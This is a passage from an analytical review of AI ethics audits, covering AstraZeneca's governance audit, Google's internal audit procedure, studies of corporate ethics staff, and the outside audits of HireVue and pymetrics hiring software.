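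The researchers had unusually good access. Over 12 months they joined weekly meetings, read working documents and listened as the auditors questioned employees. They also interviewed 18 people for an hour or two each and took notes instead of recording. They found new interviewees through earlier ones, which is a sensible way to reach people involved in an audit but tends to miss those who ignored it.

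### Deciding what counts as AI

AstraZeneca first had to decide which systems its principles covered. One manager told the researchers, "We are not doing any AI projects", and explained that the team did large-scale analysis with long-established statistical methods. The internal audit department worried that a narrow definition would leave risks unnoticed, while some managers and statisticians worried that a broad one would add paperwork to methods that already worked well. *Challenges and best practices in corporate AI governance* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2022), a companion paper written with AstraZeneca staff, reports that the company spent "countless meetings" on the question.

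The company eventually stopped looking for a precise definition and listed examples instead. A t-test, a standard way to compare the averages of two groups, is outside the scope when a researcher runs it as part of a data analysis. An automated statistical test that helps decide which patients go into which arm of a clinical trial is inside the scope because it affects what happens to patients, even though the mathematics could be the same.

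AstraZeneca then classed each system in scope as low, medium or high risk, based on how it could affect people and the company and how far it made decisions without human judgement.

*The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways to set the scope. A "switch" is a yes-or-no test, such as whether software acts with some autonomy and adapts to its context. A "ladder" ranks systems by their potential for harm. Germany's Data Ethics Commission proposed one with five levels, from no special measures to a ban. A "matrix" describes each system in several ways at once, such as by its context, data, model and task. A switch is easy to use but tends to include too much or too little, while a ladder requires someone to assess the risk of every system. AstraZeneca combined a switch, in the form of its examples, with a ladder of three levels.

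A risk ladder is weak because the people who assess the risk may have reasons to understate it. A manager who reports a serious risk may get more paperwork or lose the project. Executives who want to cut costs may also prefer fewer warnings.

The list of examples also left AstraZeneca without an inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors had to rely on the business to identify and select projects for close examination. Suppose a company has 200 AI projects and runs 20 of them badly. An auditor who picks ten at random from a full list has about a two-in-three chance of including at least one bad one. If managers choose the ten, the chance is unknown and probably lower.

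Mökander and Floridi conclude that auditors will struggle to produce verifiable claims until the whole organisation accepts the audit's scope. Dataconomy (2022) reported that by June 2022 AstraZeneca was describing an inventory and a definition of AI as two of the four foundations of its AI governance. The company had evidently recognised the gap, though completing an inventory is much harder than planning one.

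### One standard across many departments

AstraZeneca's business areas operate independently, and each could design its own AI governance as long as it was consistent with the published principles. The research and development division routinely builds AI systems, and a central office manages its data. Sales staff in the commercial division mostly use data software as a tool, and the division has no comparable central office for analytics.

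These divisions understood "risk" differently. Many researchers worked with patients or their data and thought first of harm to patients, while commercial staff tended to think of financial or contractual risk. Both divisions could therefore promise to match oversight to risk and still oversee similar systems quite differently. One employee often had to remind colleagues who had spent years on data protection that AI ethics covers more than that. The accelerator's advisers had met the same confusion among founders.

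The two papers on AstraZeneca offer different solutions. Mökander and Floridi would standardise the checks on whether departments obey laws and regulations, and let each department adapt the more open-ended questions about risk. Mökander, Sheth and colleagues in effect reply that laws vary too much between countries and sectors for a uniform legal check to be practical everywhere. They would instead put every department through a harmonised risk audit and let managers justify their own arrangements.

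An auditor can ask every department the same questions and accept different answers, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. According to Mökander and Floridi, AstraZeneca's auditors did something similar when they kept the same objective in every business area but varied how they verified it. This makes departments harder to compare, since the result depends more on the auditor's judgement. A short set of uniform checks based on the compliance document would help, because the commitments in it are the company's own and are the same in every country.

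Suppliers made a common standard even harder to achieve. When the auditors asked about the training data for one system, a participant said, "We don't have access to that data", and told them to ask the external partner. The participant had already tried to get it and failed. Mökander and Floridi warn that if only in-house systems are scrutinized, managers may outsource risky projects. They recommend adding ethical criteria to purchasing decisions and to contracts with research partners.

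The drug industry's international federation took a similar view in its AI principles, which cover third-party systems as well as those that companies develop themselves (IFPMA, 2022). AstraZeneca also has a central AI governance team whose remit includes AI that the company buys, according to the OECD's profile of Oliver Patel, who leads it. But a customer's principles do not oblige a supplier to open its records, so the customer has to negotiate for access. AstraZeneca can probably demand more from a start-up than Larkfield can from the much larger developer whose language model it rents.

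### Getting the principles known inside the company

AstraZeneca took more than six months to agree on its principles and another year to introduce them across the business. During the audit, staff in parts of the company still did not know the compliance document existed. Employees were already receiving frequent messages about other governance schemes, and the company had separate rules on data, quality, sustainability and product safety.

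Mökander and Floridi found that messages about AI governance worked best when senior executives supported them and staff could see how the rules related to their daily work. Staff also needed to know why existing procedures were not enough, which was a reasonable question in a drug company, where an unnecessary delay to a new safety tool could harm patients. One employee said that working with the ethics team had raised new points to consider when developing an AI system.

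The approaching audit led managers to discuss the principles with their teams. It also led departments to develop procedures so that they could show the auditors how they followed those principles. These preparations are the clearest change the researchers describe, and they happened before the auditors had reached any conclusions.

Several interviewees worried about how much attention the preparations took. One had to remind the team that the purpose of the work was "to do the right thing" and not to get through an audit. The concern seems justified, because a department that writes a procedure for an auditor has little reason to keep using it after the auditor leaves unless another audit is scheduled.

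### Measuring whether anything improved

AstraZeneca wanted to show progress but had no obvious metric for it. Researchers have proposed more than 20 measures of fairness alone. Some of these conflict, and companies can game any of them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The auditors therefore assessed procedures, including whether teams followed good software development practice and had suitable safeguards.

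The auditors also preferred open-ended questions to a checklist. One said that the "really rich information" came from listening to answers and following them up. Mökander and Floridi thought the most productive discussions between the auditors and AstraZeneca's experts were about how to measure a particular model, because these made both sides question what they meant by fairness or transparency. They concluded that such measures are mainly useful for prompting discussion and informing design, not for determining whether a system is ethical.

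This is good advice for a team still designing a system, but a board that has paid for an audit will also want to know whether it worked. Mökander and Floridi did not try to measure the effect of AstraZeneca's audit on its AI systems. Neither paper mentions a model that the company changed or withdrew because of the audit, or reports what the auditors concluded about any project. The audit may have led to such changes, but there is no public evidence that it made any of AstraZeneca's AI systems fairer or safer.

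A company this large could learn more about an audit's effects by auditing half of its business areas one year and the rest the next, then comparing the two halves at the end of the first year. The comparison might use simple facts, such as how many teams could say where their training data came from and how many had corrected a fault they found in testing. Some of the difference would have other causes, and staff in the second group would hear about the audit, but the comparison would still be better evidence than asking participants whether they found the audit useful.

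### What the audit cost

About four full-time employees worked on introducing AI governance at AstraZeneca during 2020 and 2021. The audit itself lasted 14 weeks and took around 2,000 hours of employees' time. Mökander, Sheth and colleagues say the auditor's fee was additional but do not give the amount.

For AstraZeneca, 2,000 hours is less than two minutes per employee, but it would occupy all ten people at Larkfield for more than five weeks. A company with one product would need fewer interviews, but Mökander and Floridi call AstraZeneca's audit "relatively light-touch", and testing individual models would have taken additional time.

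Both papers compare these figures with the European Commission's estimated cost of certifying one AI system under the EU's AI Act, which was still a proposal when the papers were published. The estimate was about €20,000, or 12% of the system's development cost. The comparison is loose because AstraZeneca's audit covered the governance of a whole company and did not lead to a certificate.

Both papers also argue that companies have clear incentives to pay for this kind of work, since problems are cheaper to fix early. Mökander and Floridi cite an estimate that a software bug can cost up to 15 times more to fix in testing than in design. But AstraZeneca's auditors did not look for bugs, and neither paper reports that the audit saved money. The AstraZeneca study therefore does not show that such audits save companies money, though they may.

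### Are these ordinary management problems?

Mökander and Floridi conclude that the main difficulties "mirror classical governance challenges". A company that wants all its factories to follow one environmental policy also has to decide what the policy covers, apply it in places that work differently, make staff aware of it and measure the results. They argue that research on AI auditing, which had concentrated on moral justifications and technical methods, also needs people who study management.

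They are right that the ordinary problems matter, because a sophisticated fairness test is of little use to a department that has never heard of the principles. But the audit's design made organisational problems much easier to find than technical ones. The auditors spent 14 weeks on interviews and documents, so they had no opportunity to discover that a model was hard to test or that two measures of fairness gave opposite results for the same patients.

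Two of the difficulties also seem more specific to AI than the conclusion implies. Companies have long argued about the scope of their policies, but it can be harder to decide whether a system counts as AI than whether a building counts as a factory, which is seldom in doubt. Drug companies are also used to relying on suppliers, but they can test a chemical ingredient when it arrives. It is harder to test a finished model for gaps in training data that the supplier will not show.

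Mökander and Floridi call AstraZeneca's efforts "highly representative" of large firms that have adopted AI principles, such as Google, Microsoft, IBM and BMW. This is plausible for the problems that come with size, but the companion paper gives three reasons why drug companies are especially well placed to do this work. They have long experience with sensitive data, they are used to operating under regulation and public trust, and their heavy research spending gives them a strong incentive to use AI without running into regulatory trouble. Regulators have since become more specific about AI. The European Medicines Agency's principles for using AI in drug development, published in January 2026, call for oversight in proportion to risk and traceable records of data.

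AstraZeneca also volunteered for the audit and had little to lose commercially from it. If the auditors had criticised its image-reading software, the company could have corrected or replaced it and gone on selling medicines, whereas a company whose only product was such software might have had to withdraw it. The case therefore provides little evidence of what happens when an auditor's advice threatens a company's main source of income.

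The researchers' ties to the company are another reason for caution. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, although Oxford administered the money and the paper discloses the arrangement. Both researchers had also argued for ethics-based audits in earlier work, so they had an intellectual stake in finding such audits feasible. Three of the companion paper's five authors were AstraZeneca employees, and Mökander and colleagues describe them as instrumental in introducing the company's AI governance. One of the three, Margi Sheth, also helps develop AI legislation on behalf of the drug industry, according to the AI Summit London's speaker profile.

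The main paper reports that the company had no inventory, that some staff had never heard of the compliance document, and that one participant could not see what the audit had to do with AI, so it does not read like publicity. Any bias is more likely to be in what the researchers left out, which readers cannot check without the auditors' report. The researchers' ties to the company matter most for the claims about business benefits, which suit the company and have the least evidence.

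### What a small developer could copy

Mökander, Sheth and colleagues recommend four practices to other companies, the first of which is to build on existing procedures instead of creating new ones. Larkfield could do this at almost no cost by adding two questions to the checks it already makes before each release, such as who examined the training data and what they found.

The second is to describe in practical terms which systems the principles cover. This took AstraZeneca many meetings, but Larkfield has only one product and could settle it in an afternoon. With ten people, Larkfield also has no independent divisions to harmonise, so it would largely avoid two of AstraZeneca's hardest problems.

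The third is to manage risk in purchasing as well as development. Larkfield can send its supplier a list of questions about the language model it rents. It probably cannot insist on answers, but it can record which questions the supplier refused to answer and tell its own customers.

The fourth is to train staff continuously and give them a way to raise concerns without blame. AstraZeneca has since introduced company-wide training that includes an accreditation in generative AI, according to IMD, a business school. Larkfield could not run a programme like that, but its founders can explain the principles to everyone in one meeting. Protecting someone who raises a concern is harder in a team of ten, because everyone will know who complained. An outside adviser whom staff can contact in confidence would help, and several start-ups could share one.

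Larkfield could not afford four full-time governance staff or a 14-week audit. It could pay an auditor for a few days, but interviews and document review would be a poor use of that time in a company with so little paperwork. The auditor would probably learn more by submitting several hundred invented CVs and comparing the scores.

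## In-house ethics staff and internal audits at large technology companies

AstraZeneca hired an outside firm to check whether it followed its principles, but technology companies often give this work to their own employees. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes one of the most detailed procedures for such internal checks, an audit conducted while a product is still in development, so that the findings can change or stop the launch. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google. The ninth, Deborah Raji, was a fellow at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include Google.

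The audit criteria are the company's own AI principles. Raji and colleagues call the process "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical". They borrow much of it from aviation and medical devices, where manufacturers keep records that let an inspector retrace how they designed a product.

### Five stages before launch

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish what the product is for, whom it could affect and which principles apply | Ethical review; social impact assessment |
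| Mapping | Find out who built what, interview them and list possible failures | Map of the people involved; interview findings |
| Artifact collection | Gather the development records and note what is missing | Checklist; descriptions of the model and data |
| Testing | Try to provoke the failures on the list | Test results; chart of ethical risks |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and plan repairs | Final risk analysis; repair plan; design history file; summary report |

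Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with an imaginary consultancy that has two clients. One wants software to identify children at risk of abuse, and the other wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles.

During scoping, the auditors hardly work with the system itself. The product team gives them its plans and confirms which principles it is following, and the auditors ask who could be harmed and how badly. A review board that includes independent experts and people from marginalised groups then gives its opinion. At this point the photo booth seems harmless, but the other project could clearly do serious harm, because a child could die if the system misses a case and a false alarm could break up a family.

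In the mapping stage, the auditors interview engineers and managers, because decisions that each made sense locally can combine badly. They also start a failure modes and effects analysis, a standard safety engineering tool that lists the ways a product could fail and the consequences of each. For the photo booth, the list includes the risk that the software won't recognise the smiles of autistic people, or of people from cultures where photographs are more formal, and so will exclude them.

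The auditors next collect two kinds of record that the product team should already have written. A model card describes how the team built a model and how well it works for different groups, and a datasheet describes where a dataset came from. About 78% of the people in the photo booth's training data are aged 45 or under. If a record is missing, the auditors can sometimes make the team write it, or they write it themselves.

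The auditors focus their tests on the worst risks found so far, choosing inputs that might make the system fail. They then rate each risk as high, medium or low according to how likely and how severe the failure is. In the last stage, they and the engineers agree on repairs. The consultancy could reasonably accept the photo booth job if it retrained the system on more varied faces and left the smile trigger off until a customer turned it on. It might delay or cancel the child abuse project.

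All these documents inform the decision to launch, change or abandon the product, which Raji and colleagues leave to the company's leadership. They do not specify how a company should choose which systems to audit, or how large a difference between groups is acceptable. Because both projects are invented, the paper cannot show how long the procedure takes or what happens when an auditor's advice would delay a real product.

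### Two pilots with missing records

In *Pragmatic auditing*, Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024) tried a simpler procedure on two real systems, adapting the three phases of an ordinary IT audit: planning, fieldwork and reporting. The researchers came from Volkswagen's machine learning laboratory and several German research institutions.

In the planning phase, the auditor and the company mark the steps to examine on a diagram of the system's life, which runs from specification, data and model to everyday use. Each step comes with questions from the European Commission's assessment list for trustworthy AI, such as whether the company explains the system's decisions to users. During fieldwork, the auditor compares what the developers specified with what they built, and can add new tests if the developers' own were badly chosen. In the report, the auditor states when the next audit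 is due or what event should trigger it, such as a run of complaints.

This procedure is designed for internal or external auditors to use at any point in a system's life, whereas the Google procedure is for a company's own staff before a launch. Benbouzid and colleagues also doubt whether an audit can show if a system is really ethical when the company has picked the principles. Their use of a public list of questions partly answers this objection. But they concede that their audits still rely heavily on the company's specifications, so the auditor could also miss a risk that the developers never thought of.

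The first pilot examined software that recommends settings for a safety component, which engineers had previously calibrated by hand. The system was almost ready for the market, and the auditors could not get all the data and models from its development because some were no longer accessible. They still found that the software ranked its recommendations without making clear how uncertain they were, so engineers might trust the top one too readily. The auditors suggested recording which settings the engineers chose, and sometimes shuffling the list to see whether the engineers noticed when a worse option came first.

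The second pilot examined the vision system of GARMI, a robot that helps elderly people with tasks such as rehabilitation exercises. The robot stops if its cameras detect an expression of pain. The project was so early that its data and models were not yet available to audit, even though ethicists had already studied the robot at length. The auditors could only tell the team what to document for next time and point out that it had to show that filming patients' faces and bodies complied with data protection law.

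One audit therefore took place after some of the records were gone, and the other before most of them existed. Benbouzid and colleagues conclude that audits should start early and continue throughout development, because late audits make compliance much more expensive. This is plausible because an engineer can record the reason for a choice in minutes at the time but may not be able to reconstruct it two years later. However, they report no hours or costs for the pilots. The 2,000 hours of staff time at AstraZeneca remain a better guide to the effort involved, although the auditors there tested no models. The pilots also took place under friendly conditions, within the consortium that was developing the procedure.

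### Ethics staff without authority

A well-documented audit achieves little if the product team can ignore it. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) examines the obstacles facing people who do ethics work at technology companies. It draws on 25 interviews of 30 to 70 minutes each, mostly with current or former ethics workers, at companies with about 6,000 employees or more. Four interviewees worked on machine learning without an ethics role. One of the researchers, Andrew Smart of Google, had been joint first author of the internal audit procedure.

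The ethics workers found their colleagues mostly friendly, but nobody had to act on their advice. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team if its concerns might delay a launch. Product managers controlled the time and money, and senior executives set launch dates with investors' expectations in mind. Teams often asked for ethics advice only after they had trained a model, by which point collecting better data or running a fairness test could delay the launch. Interviewees had better experiences when teams consulted them at the design stage, as Raji and colleagues recommend.

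Numerical targets caused a second problem. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that leaving a harmful pattern alone would lose the company more money than restraining it, and never saw proof that strong. At other companies, engineers who received software for measuring fairness asked whether they needed to reach 80% or 85%. Ethics staff often had no answer, and the Google procedure also leaves open what differences are acceptable.

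Ethics workers lacked authority, so they relied on persuasion. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams "make a better product". Another found out who had the most influence in a team before presenting any results. Ali and colleagues report that such tactics sometimes worked, and they reject the view that these jobs exist only for show. But similar problems could have different outcomes depending on who was involved. The appeal to product quality also works only when the ethical choice improves the product by the company's own measures, so it would not help someone who wanted a company to accept lower engagement.

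Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships on which persuasion depended. The intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects others had already tried. The design history file in the Google procedure, which collects an audit's records in one place, would preserve some of this knowledge, but it would help new managers only if they chose to read it.

Speaking up also carried personal risks. One man left a company where he had started the ethics work, because he expected to have to become a whistleblower one day and saw no protection for himself. Many interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist and co-author of the internal audit procedure, whose departure from Google in 2020 made headlines. They thought people from marginalised groups faced more of this pressure, and one said these people were also the most invested in the work.

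A director at another large company, by contrast, said he had never needed to consult the fairness team because the company was well managed and such issues "rarely surface", though academics had criticised it several times for racial bias in its algorithms. He was more convincing when he said that a small team could not keep auditing every product.

The study probably has biases in both directions. The researchers approached more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, so some of the worst stories may be missing. On the other hand, frustrated employees may have been more willing to talk. As an additional check, Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Similarly, 80% of the auditors in a survey that Ali and colleagues cite had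 made recommendations that were not implemented, although this figure does not show what share of their recommendations met that fate.

### Evidence since 2023

Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer (2025) ran a larger and more recent survey for *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*, with 414 respondents in 43 countries in August and September 2024. They asked AI managers what their companies did to promote ethics. Of the 60 who answered, 36 reported ethics training, 33 an ethics committee and 31 regular audits of AI systems for ethical compliance. Outside North America and Europe, 87% of managers reported audits, which implies a rate of about 40% or less within those two regions.

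These figures suggest that internal checks are fairly common, but an "audit" in this survey could be anything from a full investigation to a short meeting. The managers described their own companies, and more than half of all respondents worked for organisations with 100 or fewer people. The researchers recruited through a paid survey site and online forums, so the sample may not represent AI developers in general.

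The managers also disagreed about who was responsible for making sure that teams followed ethical principles. They could choose more than one answer, and 64% named the development team, 64% named upper management, and only 43% named an ethics committee. It makes sense for engineers to share some of the responsibility, because they know the system best. But an ethics committee may have little to do if the people who must meet the launch date also decide whether the product is ethical enough.

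Three of the respondents with experience of AI development were ethicists or members of legal teams. They said that their companies evaluated systems for ethical problems at project milestones or after an incident, and none chose the option of doing so before deployment. Three people are too few to establish a pattern, and the researchers had mainly looked for people with technical skills. An AI researcher gave a more telling answer when asked about the ethics statements that accompany academic papers. "Honestly I lie", the researcher wrote, explaining that the statements were always variations on the same two sentences saying that the work posed no risk.

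The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) reports on interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research, led by Alessia Vlasceanu, a computer scientist at the university. The resulting paper, *Who Governs the Builders?*, uses the term "compliance theatre" for organisations that signal a commitment to ethics without consistently acting on it. Engineers could name the risks in their systems and the safeguards they wanted, but said that deadlines, tick-box procedures and rewards for speed kept them from adding those safeguards. They also said that raising concerns could damage their careers.

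Compliance theatre, unlike ethics washing, can happen without anyone intending it. An engineer can fill in every form honestly while the product stays the same. The finding also supports Ali and colleagues with evidence from people who build the systems rather than the ethics staff who advise them. However, engineers have a reason to present themselves as conscientious and blame their employers, and the Manchester researchers plan a larger survey to test their results.

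Vlasceanu concludes that training individual engineers harder will not solve the problem. This seems to conflict with the review by Deng and colleagues, in which most studies found that practitioners lacked the expertise for responsible AI work. But recognizing unfairness takes different knowledge from correcting it. An engineer may see that an automated decision is unfair without knowing which measure of fairness to use or how to repair the model. Training would help fill those gaps, but only if the engineer also had time to use it.

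Companies may also be hiring fewer people whose main job is ethics. In *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development*, Donig tracked jobs in what she calls the responsible technology workforce. Ethics-focused positions, such as AI ethicists and algorithmic auditors, fell from 58% of these jobs in 2021 to 8% by 2025, while technical compliance roles grew rapidly. Because these are shares of a changing total, they do not show how many ethicists lost their jobs. The change could even give the remaining staff more influence, since compliance officers can point to a law, which ethicists often cannot do. But companies could then have nobody to raise issues that the law does not cover.

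### The case for internal audits and the case against

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews 58 publications on audits of how the parts of an AI system work together and with their surroundings. Nearly three-quarters used an internal approach, which Davis and colleagues suggest is because developers and managers have the access such audits need. About two-thirds of the publications proposed an audit method instead of applying an existing one, so the three-quarters figure is not an estimate of what companies do.

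The best argument for internal audits is that employees have access to the training data, the design records and the engineers, who can explain why a test was dropped. The other main advantage is timing. Raji and colleagues point out that outsiders usually examine a product after its release, when it may already have hurt people, whereas an internal auditor can recommend a change while it is still easy to make. A good internal audit also leaves records that an outside auditor can use later.

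Internal auditors' advantages in access and timing are not inherent. Davis and colleagues note that a shared inspection programme for medical devices gives regulators full access to the systems they audit, even though manufacturers have trade secrets too. An AI developer could likewise give outside auditors access before a launch, or a law could require it. The present difference in access is therefore as much a reason to give outside auditors more access as to prefer internal ones.

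The main objection to internal audits is that the auditors have a conflict of interest. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share their employer's interests, and warn that audits could become "acts of reputation management". They add that in industries such as aviation and pharmaceuticals, internal audits are only one part of a wider system of checks. The literature on AI audits describes little of that wider system. Fewer than 5% of the publications that Davis and colleagues reviewed referred to an established standard or certification, and many divided the auditing among people who were neither external nor independent. Davis and colleagues write that in such cases "the auditor effectively becomes the auditee".

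Outside checks do not remove every danger, but that is a poor argument for relying on a company's own checks alone. Davis and colleagues begin with the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX 8 in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people in an industry with compulsory audits. Investigators found that Boeing had updated the aircraft's control software without adequate review.

Secrecy makes the conflict of interest harder to detect. If the imaginary consultancy launched its photo booth without retraining it, the auditors' warning would appear in the summary report, which customers would never see. Outsiders cannot distinguish an audit that found nothing from one whose findings the company ignored. Some confidentiality is useful, because engineers are more likely to admit mistakes when their words will stay private. A company could protect them and still publish what the auditors examined, the criteria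 they used and how many of their recommendations it carried out.

### Giving ethics staff more power

Ali and colleagues found a few companies that had already made ethics reviews compulsory. Product teams there had to complete an impact assessment at the start of development, and a committee had to approve any use the assessment classed as sensitive. The interviewees mostly liked this because teams could not avoid the ethics staff, and several compared it with the privacy and security checks that were already routine at their companies.

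Even when reviews are compulsory, a company needs enough staff to carry them out. Suppose it has ten ethics staff who each work 45 weeks a year, and a full audit takes two of them four weeks. Each audit uses eight of their 450 working weeks, so they can complete at most 56 a year. If the company launches 300 AI products and features in that time, more than four-fifths will go unaudited. Someone other than the product teams should choose the riskiest ones to audit, because product teams have the same reason as managers at AstraZeneca to understate their own risks.

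The review could also become compliance theatre. Raji and colleagues advise against yes-or-no questions and would ask engineers to describe how they assessed a risk, because that is harder to do without thinking. The Manchester researchers want regulators to look beyond the documents and check whether safeguards work in practice. Both points favour reviewing a product during design, when changes are easy, and again before launch to see whether the team made them, though the second review matters only if the reviewers can delay the launch.

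That power has to come from senior management or the board. Raji and colleagues observe that internal financial auditors typically have unrestricted access to records and staff, and that the head of internal audit decides how much evidence they need. An ethics team with the same standing could insist on seeing a missing datasheet. If it also reported to the board, a product manager could not suppress its findings, and a reorganisation lower in the company would be less likely to interrupt its work.

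None of these studies tested such a reporting line, so the case for it rests on what interviewees said they lacked. It would probably help most when directors do not know about a problem, and less when they know but prefer the revenue, since they are also under pressure from investors. Requiring the board to give written reasons for rejecting a serious finding would at least leave a record for a later auditor or a court.

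Whistleblower protection is meant for cases where these routes fail. Ali and colleagues call for it, and a policy brief on their study from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, suggests that regulation could both protect ethics workers and push executives to take ethics seriously. With such protection, the man who left his company for lack of it might have stayed. But a law against dismissing whistleblowers does little for someone who is passed over for promotion and cannot prove why. Many ethical objections also concern legal conduct, so a law that covers only reports of lawbreaking would miss them. Protection would also have to override non-disclosure agreements, which kept some people from talking even to researchers who promised them anonymity.

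## Private audit firms and the companies that pay them

Developers whose customers would not trust an internal audit can hire an outside auditor. An outside auditor has no launch date to meet but usually depends on the developer for payment. In 2020 two American developers of hiring software, HireVue and pymetrics, paid for very different outside audits, and each later released a report on its audit.

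### HireVue and ORCAA

HireVue's software scores recorded video interviews and games, and more than 700 employers used the company's products by early 2021. In a complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission, the privacy group EPIC accused the company of falsely denying that it used facial recognition (*In re HireVue*). A HireVue executive said in 2019 that facial analysis could account for 10% to 30% of a candidate's score, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*.

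HireVue hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) calls the audit "an extended conversation". The audit took place in April and May 2020 and covered one use of HireVue's hiring software, the ready-made assessments for early-career candidates. These gave each candidate eight scores for qualities such as adaptability and problem solving. The highest-ranked candidates went on to an interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewed the rest. ORCAA did not examine HireVue's custom assessments, which predict results such as an employee's sales.

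The auditors read HireVue's documents and interviewed its staff, a customer, a fairness researcher, and organisations that represented minority and neuro-atypical candidates about how the software could fail and what that would mean for them. They arranged the answers in a grid, which they call an ethical matrix, and agreed with HireVue on which concerns to address first. They did not examine the training data or the code. HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told The Markup that the company had not limited the auditors' access (*Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*, 2021).

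The conversations did uncover a problem with how the software handled short answers. It sent about 5% of videos to a human reviewer because they contained too little speech to score. HireVue found that the rate differed between ethnic groups, mainly because minority candidates gave more very short answers, such as "I don't know". The company began to score those answers automatically, which closed the gap. ORCAA does not say whether the change improved anyone's chances of an interview.

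ORCAA's main conclusion was that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". ORCAA relied on HireVue's account of its statistical tests and accepted its assurances about which repairs were complete. ORCAA disclosed this reliance and the audit's narrow scope in its report.

HireVue's press release (2021) quoted the audit's favourable conclusion and said that ORCAA had examined "a representative use case", although ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative" of the business. Zuloaga defended the word "representative" to The Markup, saying that the case overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates take. She also said that ORCAA had asked to concentrate on a single case, and ORCAA says that it encouraged HireVue to pick a challenging one. By both accounts, the final choice of case was at least partly HireVue's.

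Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, accused HireVue of ethics washing. HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, denied that the company had misrepresented the audit and said he was proud of the result. The company added that it had made the report public, although readers first had to sign a legal agreement. O'Neil told The Markup that she could not comment on the audit. An ORCAA colleague told VentureBeat that criticism of how HireVue released the results should be seen in light of the lack of legal standards for audits.

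According to ORCAA's report, HireVue began phasing out facial analysis before the audit, though many people heard about both in the same week and could easily have credited the audit with the change. Parker attributed the phase-out to bad press and to an internal assessment that the benefit was too small to justify the concern.

### pymetrics and Northeastern University

Job applicants at pymetrics' clients play a dozen short games based on psychological experiments. Pymetrics trains a separate model for each job, using the play of 50 to 100 of the client's best employees as examples of what to look for. Before delivering a model, pymetrics tests it on a reference group, typically more than 10,000 earlier players who have stated their sex and ethnicity. The model's impact ratio (one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate) must be at least 0.8, the threshold in the "four-fifths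 rule" of American hiring guidelines. If no model passes, pymetrics doesn't deliver one.

In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues describe how a team from Northeastern University in Boston checked these claims in summer 2020. The team asked whether the code applied the rule correctly, whether the models used sex or ethnicity as inputs, and whether a dishonest client or a careless employee could get a biased model past the test.

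The auditors and pymetrics took several steps to protect the audit's independence. pymetrics paid the university through a grant instead of paying the researchers directly, and it paid in full before it saw any findings. The contract let the auditors publish unfavourable results after giving the company 30 days to fix the problems. Only code, data and internal manuals were confidential. The auditors put the contract and the budget online, and they did not tell pymetrics which tests they planned to run. They considered working for free but decided this would set a precedent few other auditors could afford to follow.

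They also had far more access than ORCAA had used. pymetrics gave them its source code, the working files for seven completed models and the full data for one of them. The auditors invented biased training data, as a dishonest client might, and tried to produce an unfair model that the software would approve, but failed. They also tried different ways of filling in missing game results, which were more common in some ethnic groups than others, and found that the choice of method made little difference to the fairness test.

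The auditors found one weakness. Nothing in pymetrics' software stopped an employee from skipping the fairness test and releasing a model. Instead, pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second employee's review, which the auditors judged reasonable. They concluded that pymetrics had passed.

The two sides had agreed beforehand on what the auditors would not question. The auditors accepted the four-fifths rule as the measure of fairness and did not test combined groups such as Black women. pymetrics had shown interest in these groups, but according to the paper, choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard beyond the regulations could expose the company to a legal dispute. The auditors also did not assess whether skill at the games predicts success at work, because as computer scientists they felt unqualified to judge.

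The paper has eight authors, four of whom worked for pymetrics. According to a footnote, these four contributed to the background, design and discussion but did not write or alter the audit's methods or results. The arrangement is still awkward, because readers have to trust that the audit's conclusions are independent even though pymetrics employees co-wrote the paper.

In Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, Engler compares ORCAA's audit of HireVue with an audit of pymetrics by academics. He calls the pymetrics audit much more thorough, although he notes that it disclosed no bias figures for finished models. He points out that the academics had other sources of income, whereas ORCAA depended directly on clients. Two audits are too few to show that this caused the difference. Engler adds that the HireVue exercise might count as a case study instead of an audit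 under his proposed standards.

### What happened to real applicants

A later study shows that even the better audit could guarantee little. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records of 4.2 million applications that pymetrics had scored between December 2018 and December 2022, under an agreement that gave the company no power to edit or veto the research.

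The overall figures looked acceptable. The software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. But employers hire for particular jobs, and the ratio for one job can be low even when the overall ratio is acceptable. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black people apply for each of two jobs. The software passes 60 white and 40 Black applicants for the first job, and 40 white and 60 Black applicants for the second. The overall ratio is 1, but the ratio for the first job is 40/60, or 0.67.

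When Bommasani and colleagues analyzed each position separately, they found a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data. Those 82 positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black candidates. If the software had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most-selected group, 11,513 more of their applications would have gone forward. The true number may be higher, because only about 40% of all applicants stated their race.

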